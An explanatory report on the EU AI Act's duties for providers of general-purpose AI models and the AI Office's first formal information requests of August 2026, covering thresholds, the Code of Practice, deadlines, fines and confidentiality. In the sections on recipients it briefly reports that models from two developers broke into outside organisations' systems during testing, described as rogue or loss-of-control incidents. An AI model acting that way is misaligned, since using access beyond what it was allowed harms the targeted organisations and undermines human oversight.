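# What the EU AI Office asked AI model providers in its first information requests, August 2026

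## The duties the AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large models on which companies build those products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop the models. It gained the power to enforce Chapter V on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Some of its questions were about safety and security, others about copyright and training data. The questions relate to a fairly short list of duties, most of them in Articles 52 to 55.

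EU lawmakers amended the Act just before enforcement began, through a regulation nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the whole amended Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows only one real change to Chapter V, which concerns codes of practice.

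### Which models and which companies

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, which makes it harder for a company to work out whether the law covers its model.

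The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, set a compute threshold for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's own summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low enough that some models that can run on a good laptop exceed it. The guidelines cite eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives their training compute as 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

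The threshold is also only a guide. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who described models over the threshold as "indicatively" general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) points out, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

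A company is the provider of a model if it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model, and wherever it has its offices. Most of the duties depend on placing the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

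A company that builds a model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has placed the model on the market, even if it never sells the model itself, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025. There is an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

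Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not take on a provider's duties. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) becomes a provider in its own right only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI that escapes human control.

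Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as the number of users, access to tools and level of autonomy.

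A provider whose model is over the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The European Commission has indicated that it may agree if the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

It is unclear how long the 10^25 compute threshold will remain useful. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July amendment left the threshold unchanged, though the Commission can still raise it under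 Article 51(3) without new legislation. Until it does, a tier that the Commission described in 2025 as covering "a handful of companies" will keep growing as compute gets cheaper.

### The two tiers of duties

The tiers are cumulative: a provider of a model with systemic risk owes everything in the table.

| Which providers | Article | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53(1)(a) | Write technical documentation of the model, its training, testing and evaluation results; keep it current; give it to the AI Office on request |
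| All | 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limits |
| All | 53(1)(c) | Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law |
| All | 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template |
| All from outside the EU | 54 | Appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market |
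| Systemic risk | 52(1) | Notify the Commission within two weeks of the model having high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will |
| Systemic risk | 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing |
| Systemic risk | 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use |
| Systemic risk | 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay |
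| Systemic risk | 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |

EU copyright law lets authors and publishers opt their works out of text and data mining, and a provider's copyright policy must cover identifying and complying with those opt-outs. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

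The authorised representative must check that the provider has met its duties and keep the technical documentation available for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Of the documents in the table, providers have to publish only the training-content summary. The rest go to the AI Office or to business customers, and confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether most of these documents exist, which is a large part of why the power to demand information matters so much to enforcement.

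When the duties start to apply is less clear than the table suggests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and Article 55(1)(b) mentions risks from development. The European Commission reads several of the duties as covering the development of models that a company intends to release. How far they apply to models that a company has not yet released is disputed.

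### The exemption for open models

Providers that release their models as open source are exempt from some of these duties. They don't have to write technical documentation or documentation for companies that build on the model (Article 53(2)), or appoint an authorised representative (Article 54(6)). All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

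To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the model's parameters, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), and information on its architecture and use.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer patch every copy or cut off a user who abuses it, and people can remove its safeguards. For that reason, the European Commission has warned that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before an open release.

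### The Code of Practice

Phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity" do not specify how much is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. The code is voluntary, and 13 independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Both chapters are for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter describes how to manage systemic risks and is relevant only to providers with duties under Article 55.

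Signing the Code of Practice gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. The AI Office may consider a company's adherence to the Code when monitoring it, and may count commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

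Signing a code of practice does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which would require the regulator to start by assuming that the company complies. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only a European harmonised standard, a formal technical standard, can provide that. Lawmakers repeated the point in recital 41 of the July 2026 amendment, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" (Council of the EU, 2026). The AI Office can therefore still demand documents from a signatory and find that it has broken the Act.

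The one change to Chapter V, explained in the same recital, removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Lawmakers considered this power unnecessary. Article 53(4) still refers to "an approved code of practice", but the sensible reading, given in the recital, is that providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

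Companies that do not sign the code of practice have the same duties. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 signatories at the launch, and every large company it named then is still on the list. xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

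Meta has not signed the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported that its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers of open models, have not signed either, but the European Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have.

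### When the duties apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. During that year, the office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

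Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. A company asked in August 2026 about a model from early 2025 could fairly reply that its deadline was still a year away.

In practice, the later deadline covers fewer products than it might seem to, because companies replace their leading models so often. It is less clear which deadline applies to an old model that its provider keeps updating. The European Commission treats different stages of a model's development as one model, so a provider could argue that a much-revised model from 2024 still has the later deadline. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning.

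### A worked example

Tamarack, an invented Canadian company, has two text models. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

Tamarack's small model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That is above the threshold for a general-purpose model and far below the one for systemic risk. Tamarack released the model in March 2026, free of charge and under an open-source licence, and made the weights and the other required information public. Tamarack must still provide a copyright policy and a training-content summary, and cooperate with the Commission. It does not have to prepare either set of documentation or, for this model, appoint an authorised representative.

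The large model has 400 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Tamarack settled the plan for the training run on 1 December 2025, knowing that it would cross this threshold. Its notification was therefore due by 15 December 2025, about six months before it began selling access in the EU in June 2026. It also needed an authorised representative before the June release. All four duties in Article 53(1) and all four in Article 55(1) apply, and publishing the weights would not remove any of them.

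Small changes in these facts would change the duties. If the small model had come out in June 2025, Tamarack would have until August 2027 to write its copyright policy and summary. If the licence had forbidden modification, Tamarack would have to provide the full documentation and appoint a representative for the small model as well. If a German start-up retrained the small model using more than 6 × 10^22 operations, a third of the original compute, it would become a provider too, but its duties would cover only its changes.

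## The letters of August 2026: dates, recipients and the two categories of questions

On Monday 24 August 2026, about three weeks after getting its new powers, the AI Office used them for the first time and sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. The letters do not appear to be public. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, and Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. These three agree on the main points, but press reports differ on how many companies got which questions, and in what order.

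### When the AI Office sent them

Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Commission officials do not seem to have named the exact day in public, but what they told the press that week is consistent with this date.

On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its enforcement powers for the first time that week. The letters must therefore have gone out on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. That afternoon, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* for the regulatory news service MLex, cited a Commission spokesman as saying that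 more than 30 companies had received them.

Virkkunen also spoke publicly about the AI Act that Monday. *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says* (Borak, 2026) reports her argument that the law provides safeguards against hostile actors who want to exploit AI. The timing of her remarks does not show that the letters went out that day.

The letters cannot have been sent on 29 August, the date some accounts give, because two outlets had already reported them on 26 August. The mistake probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* places the post on the weekend before 1 September, which fell on 29 and 30 August.

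The Commission spoke to the wider press about the requests on Tuesday 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, places the statement at the midday briefing. AFP reported it as that day's news, so someone who read only the AFP story could easily date the EU's first enforcement step a week too late.

### The two categories of questions

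Virkkunen told Euractiv that one set of questions, about safety and security, went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The questions covered model theft, access for external evaluators and the monitoring of models in use. These matters fall mainly under Article 55, so "most advanced" presumably means models with systemic risk, although Euractiv does not quote her using the legal term.

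The other set concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that the AI Office had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-content summary or answered its informal questions about copyright. The copyright and summary duties apply to every provider, so far more companies could have received these questions than the security ones.

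Officials and journalists often call the second category "copyright and transparency". The name is a little confusing because other transparency rules, on matters such as making AI-generated images identifiable, also took effect on 2 August. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, mentions labelling when describing the second category. This seems to be background on the Act, and nothing in Virkkunen's account suggests that the AI Office asked model providers about labelling.

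Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while Borak gives the same figure for all the requests, which covered safety, security and how companies train their models. Both can be true, but if some companies received only security questions, the overall total was higher than the copyright total.

The accounts disagree more about the order of events. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* reprints a Reuters article based on an interview with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the article, the Commission asked more than 30 companies in late August about safety and security, and "subsequently" sought information on transparency and copyright.

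The earlier reports are more convincing on this point. Euractiv reported both categories on 26 August, Borak's spokesman mentioned training the same day, and on 1 September Regnier told reporters that the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright. The Reuters sentence is background, not a quotation from Virkkunen. The article's next paragraph gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but the Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3%, so the writer may have been working quickly. The AI Office may have sent more copyright questions in September, but the other reports do not mention a second round.

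### Who received them

The Commission has not named any recipients of the August letters. It has confirmed only broad groups, including developers of the most advanced models. Borak's spokesman said the recipients included companies in the US, Europe and Asia, and Virkkunen told Reuters in October that they included Chinese companies.

Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. The fact that Euractiv asked them does not show that any of the five received a letter.

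OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest companies to confirm as recipients. Both had disclosed in July that their models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, and most coverage of the letters mentioned those incidents, so it was natural to assume that the two companies were the AI Office's main targets.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This reason might apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, had reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was talking to the two companies, and on 1 September Regnier again said that it was in close contact with them. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* adds that the Commission confirmed these contacts without saying whether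 either company had received a formal request.

None of this shows that the AI Office skipped them. A conversation about one hacking incident covers much less than a full account of how a company secures its models, and the AI Office may well have wanted both.

The two companies did receive formal requests at some point. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating them over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the AI Office sent the requests after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. This is consistent with the AI Office relying on informal dialogue with them in August and sending formal requests only later.

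Virkkunen's own remarks at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October were less specific. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reported her view that hacking incidents and "so-called rogue AI" undermine trust in the technology. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She had listed the same subjects to Euractiv in August, and the quoted remarks do not name a company. She may have been describing the August letters, and Euronews may have made the connection to the two incidents itself.

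There is better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic faced separate questions in the autumn. On 9 October Virkkunen attended a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a European Commission notice from 25 November, says that since then the panel has contributed questions to requests to both companies about "loss-of-control incidents". The two companies are the only confirmed recipients of any request so far, but it is unclear whether they also got letters in August.

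Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also plausible recipients, though nobody has confirmed this. None of them has signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office has less standard paperwork from them. Even if all 21 signatories to the full Code got a letter, at least ten letters went to companies that have not signed it in full.

Virkkunen's reasons for choosing recipients suggest that the AI Office mostly wrote to companies it knew too little about. It left some companies it was already talking to out of the security requests, and sent the copyright requests to companies that had published nothing or had not replied. A letter about security is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office suspects a company of anything, and a company that got no letter can't take that as approval. A letter about copyright is somewhat stronger evidence, because a missing summary may itself break the Act. Even so, *EU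 AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a note from the testing and certification company Nemko, rightly stresses that the Commission has only requested information and has not disclosed any findings.

### Mätzler's account of the letters

Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that represents general-purpose AI providers. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where the Commission makes a simple request by letter instead of by formal decision.

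Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on their obligations under Article 55. This implies that all recipients received a common set of questions and a smaller group received extra ones.

The common set was probably wider than copyright. In Mätzler's reading, the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have done several things already:

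- checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk
- drafted the necessary documentation
- appointed a representative
- signed the Code of Practice, or complied with its three chapters in another way

These are Mätzler's conclusions about the AI Office's expectations, not a list of its questions, but they suggest that the letter covered more than copyright. Regnier said the questionnaires "mostly" concerned safety and copyright, so they may also have covered other subjects.

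This account fits reasonably well with Virkkunen's. If more than 30 companies got a common letter that included copyright questions, and a few of them also got the Article 55 questions, then Euractiv and Borak were both right about the number. Virkkunen would have picked out the two subjects that mattered most to a journalist.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on how the AI Office decided which questions to send each provider. Tamarack, the invented Canadian company, has a small open model and a large model with systemic risk. Suppose it had published both training-content summaries and answered every informal question about copyright, but had never discussed security with the AI Office. Under Virkkunen's criteria, it should have got the security questions and nothing on copyright. Mätzler's description implies that it should have got the common letter, including its copyright questions,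 plus the Article 55 questions.

The most likely explanation is that the AI Office used Virkkunen's criteria to decide which companies to write to, then sent them all the same basic letter. That would have been much less work than tailoring more than 30 letters. But Mätzler may have been generalising from letters to Prighter's own clients. If none of those clients got security questions alone, Mätzler would have had no reason to think such letters existed.

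### How close each source is to the letters

The table lists the main sources, starting with the closest.

| Source | Connection to the letters | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mätzler | Founder of a firm that represents providers | The exact date, the title and the additional Article 55 questions |
| Euractiv | Interviewed Virkkunen in the week of sending | The two categories and the reasons for choosing recipients |
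| Borak | Cited a Commission spokesman on 26 August | The regions, and the total of more than 30 |
| AFP | Reported the Commission's statement of 1 September | The LinkedIn post and the Commission's silence on names |
| Dunya News | Reprinted a Reuters interview from six weeks later | Requests to Chinese companies, and the first word of replies |
| TIC's en la Web, Nemko and Bot Mutiny | Retold what officials had said to others | Commentary, and details from articles behind paywalls |

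Mätzler is close to the letters but not neutral. Prighter's business is representing providers, which gives Mätzler a commercial reason to present the requests as demanding and to include appointing a representative among the AI Office's expectations. This is a reason for some caution about tone, but there is little reason to doubt the date or the title, which other recipients could easily contradict.

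As a politician, Virkkunen was under pressure to show that the EU could respond to the summer's incidents, so she had reason to emphasise security. That makes it useful that she also volunteered a less flattering detail, that the AI Office had not sent the request to every provider.

None of these sources gives the full wording of a letter, the number of questions or the deadline for replies. It is also unclear whether three or fifteen companies got the security questions. Article 91 requires every request to set a deadline, but the only public clue to the timing is from 9 October, when Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses, so at least some companies had replied within 46 days.

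## What a request for information obliges a provider to do

A company that receives a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act must answer it completely and accurately by the deadline in the letter. The request is not an accusation and does not open a formal case. But the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer and, on the best reading of the Act, for not answering. Some reporting contradicts that last point. The AI Office added to the confusion by titling its August letters "Simple request for information", because under other EU laws a company is free to ignore a simple request.

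### Article 91, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The additional information probably matters more. Developers of open models don't have to write technical documentation, but the AI Office can still ask them how they respect copyright opt-outs. Some of the security questions concern daily practices that a company may never have written down. But the information must be necessary for assessing compliance, so a provider could reasonably refuse to disclose, say, its pricing plans.

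Under paragraph 2, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, but it doesn't have to, so a provider can't object that a request came without warning. In practice, talks often come first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

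Paragraph 3 lets the Scientific Panel ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf. The panel must justify asking, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work. It is unclear whether the panel used this procedure for its autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under paragraph 4, the letter must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The paragraph sets no minimum time for a reply.

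The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed procedural rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, two weeks before the letters went out. When the Commission sets a deadline, it must consider the interests of the companies concerned. It can grant an extension if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons.

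The same rules require companies to send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, not the day the company sends it, so a reply sent at the last minute may count as late. If a file is unusable or contains malware, it counts as not received, although the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

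Under paragraph 5, the provider or its EU representative "shall supply the information requested". For a company, the people legally authorised to act for it must do this. Lawyers can reply for a client, but the client remains fully responsible for the answer. For example, if lawyers for Tamarack, an invented company, leave an embarrassing security audit out of their reply, the Commission can fine Tamarack.

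### Can the Commission fine a company for ignoring the first letter?

Press reports conflict on when a provider can be fined for not answering a request. Euractiv reported that if a request goes unanswered, the Commission can send a new one, and that a company risks a fine for silence only after that. Three weeks earlier, Stan (2026) had written in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is "finable on its own".

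The text of the Act supports Stan. Article 91 makes answering compulsory. Under Article 101(1)(b), the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information" (European Commission, *Article 101*). Neither article mentions a second request. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen also told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information would become "mandatory" in August 2026.

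Euractiv's version accurately describes some other EU laws. In competition cases, a company can ignore a simple request without being fined, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. To require an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, and it can then fine the company for not responding.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, follows the same pattern. When the Commission demands information by decision under the DSA, it must also mention the periodic penalty payments that build up while a company refuses to comply, and the right to challenge the decision in court. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* contains the text.

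Article 91 can reasonably be read the same way, because its list of what the letter must contain closely matches the DSA's list for a simple request. Both require a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and neither requires a warning about fines for not replying or any mention of the courts. It would be a little odd if the Commission could fine a company for not replying but did not have to warn it of that.

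The July 2026 amendment makes this argument much weaker. It added Article 75a, which gives the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, separates simple requests from requests by decision. In a simple request under Article 75a, the AI Office must tell the company that "there is no obligation to provide the information requested". The same lawmakers left Article 91 without this distinction, although they could have used the same wording there if they had wanted two steps for models as well.

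Article 75a belongs to a separate regime and applies mainly to systems that a company builds on its own model and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was still consulting on procedural rules for it. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model could get letters under both regimes, and calling a request "simple" would make the reply voluntary only for the letter about the chatbot.

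The AI Office may still have decided to send a second letter even though the Act doesn't require one, which would explain both the title of the letters and Euractiv's account. If the August letters told recipients that they were free not to answer, a company that relied on this would have a good defence against a fine, because a fine requires intent or negligence. Without such a statement, a company that ignores the first letter is relying on the Commission to choose not to fine it.

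### From a request to a fine

A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers over model providers. The table lists the others in the order the Commission would normally use them.

| Step | Legal basis | When the Commission can take it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | When it needs information to assess compliance | Answer by the deadline |
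| Model evaluation | Article 92 | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Request for measures | Article 93 | When measures are necessary and appropriate | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Opening of proceedings | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5 | When it is considering a fine | Nothing yet |
| Fine | Article 101 | After giving the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond | Pay, or go to court |

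For models, the closest thing to a formal investigation is the opening of proceedings, but the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before then. A headline about the EU "investigating" an AI company may therefore mean only that the company has received questions.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it must request information first. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without a prior request, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board.

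An evaluation is much more intrusive than a questionnaire. The Commission has to request access by decision, and it can ask for the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can demand at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". So if a provider admitted in its reply that its model's weights were badly protected, the AI Office would normally have to evaluate the model before the Commission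 could require a fix.

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission pull a model from the market without an evaluation, but requires one before the Commission can order better safeguards. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and since any measure must be "necessary and appropriate", a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend in most cases. Regnier mentioned this power on 11 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

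If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during a structured dialogue, to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the Commission's file only at this stage, so a provider answering an Article 91 request has no right to see what other information the AI Office has about it.

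The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Every request for information about the breach restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. If Tamarack gives a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission has until 1 October 2031 to fine it. Another request from the AI Office about the matter in October 2029 would move the deadline to October 2034, and further requests could move it to October 2036 at the latest. Time spent in court can extend the deadline further.

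### The maximum fine

The ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For two companies, this works out as follows:

- Tamarack has a turnover of EUR 200 million. Three per cent of that is EUR 6 million, which is less than EUR 15 million, so the ceiling is EUR 15 million, or 7.5% of turnover.
- A large competitor has a turnover of EUR 10 billion. Three per cent is EUR 300 million, so that is the ceiling.

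The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, and a start-up with no revenue could in theory be fined EUR 15 million. The July amendment gave some mid-sized companies the lower of the two limits for fines concerning AI systems, but it did not extend this to model providers.

The maximum fine for ignoring a request for information is the same as for breaching the underlying duties. In practice, a fine for a late reply should be far lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

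Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not say when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. For AI systems, the July amendment allows payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply. It is doubtful that the Commission can impose daily payments on a model provider that refuses to answer.

### Who sees the answers

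Article 78 matters to providers, perhaps as much as the fines do, because an honest answer about how a company protects its weights would be very useful to anyone planning to steal them. The article requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. The Commission must ask only for data that is strictly necessary, secure it properly, and delete it once it is no longer needed.

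The Commission can still share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential. If it opens proceedings to fine one company, the file may include another company's documents. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read those documents in full, under strict terms, but its own staff cannot.

In fine proceedings, the Commission can ask a provider to mark its business secrets, justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

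### Can the AI Office check the answers?

A questionnaire has the obvious weakness of relying on the company's own answers. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised this objection in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results, and to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

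The AI Office doesn't have to rely on a provider's answers alone, because it can evaluate the model itself. Evaluation works well for checking claims about the model's behaviour. If a company says its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, evaluators can try to make it help. Evaluation works less well for claims about the company, such as how carefully it vets employees who can copy the weights. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help check some of these claims, but Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no power to enter a company's offices or question its staff.

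The AI Office does have those powers over the AI systems covered by Article 75a. It can enter premises in the EU, copy records and ask employees for explanations. It can use what it collects for the purposes of the whole AI Act, so an inspection of a company's chatbot might produce evidence about the underlying model. Using the powers this way is untested, and a company could argue that the AI Office was using its powers over systems to get around the limits on its powers over models.

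Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models. An employee who knows that a company's answer was false can report it, which makes lying to the AI Office much riskier.

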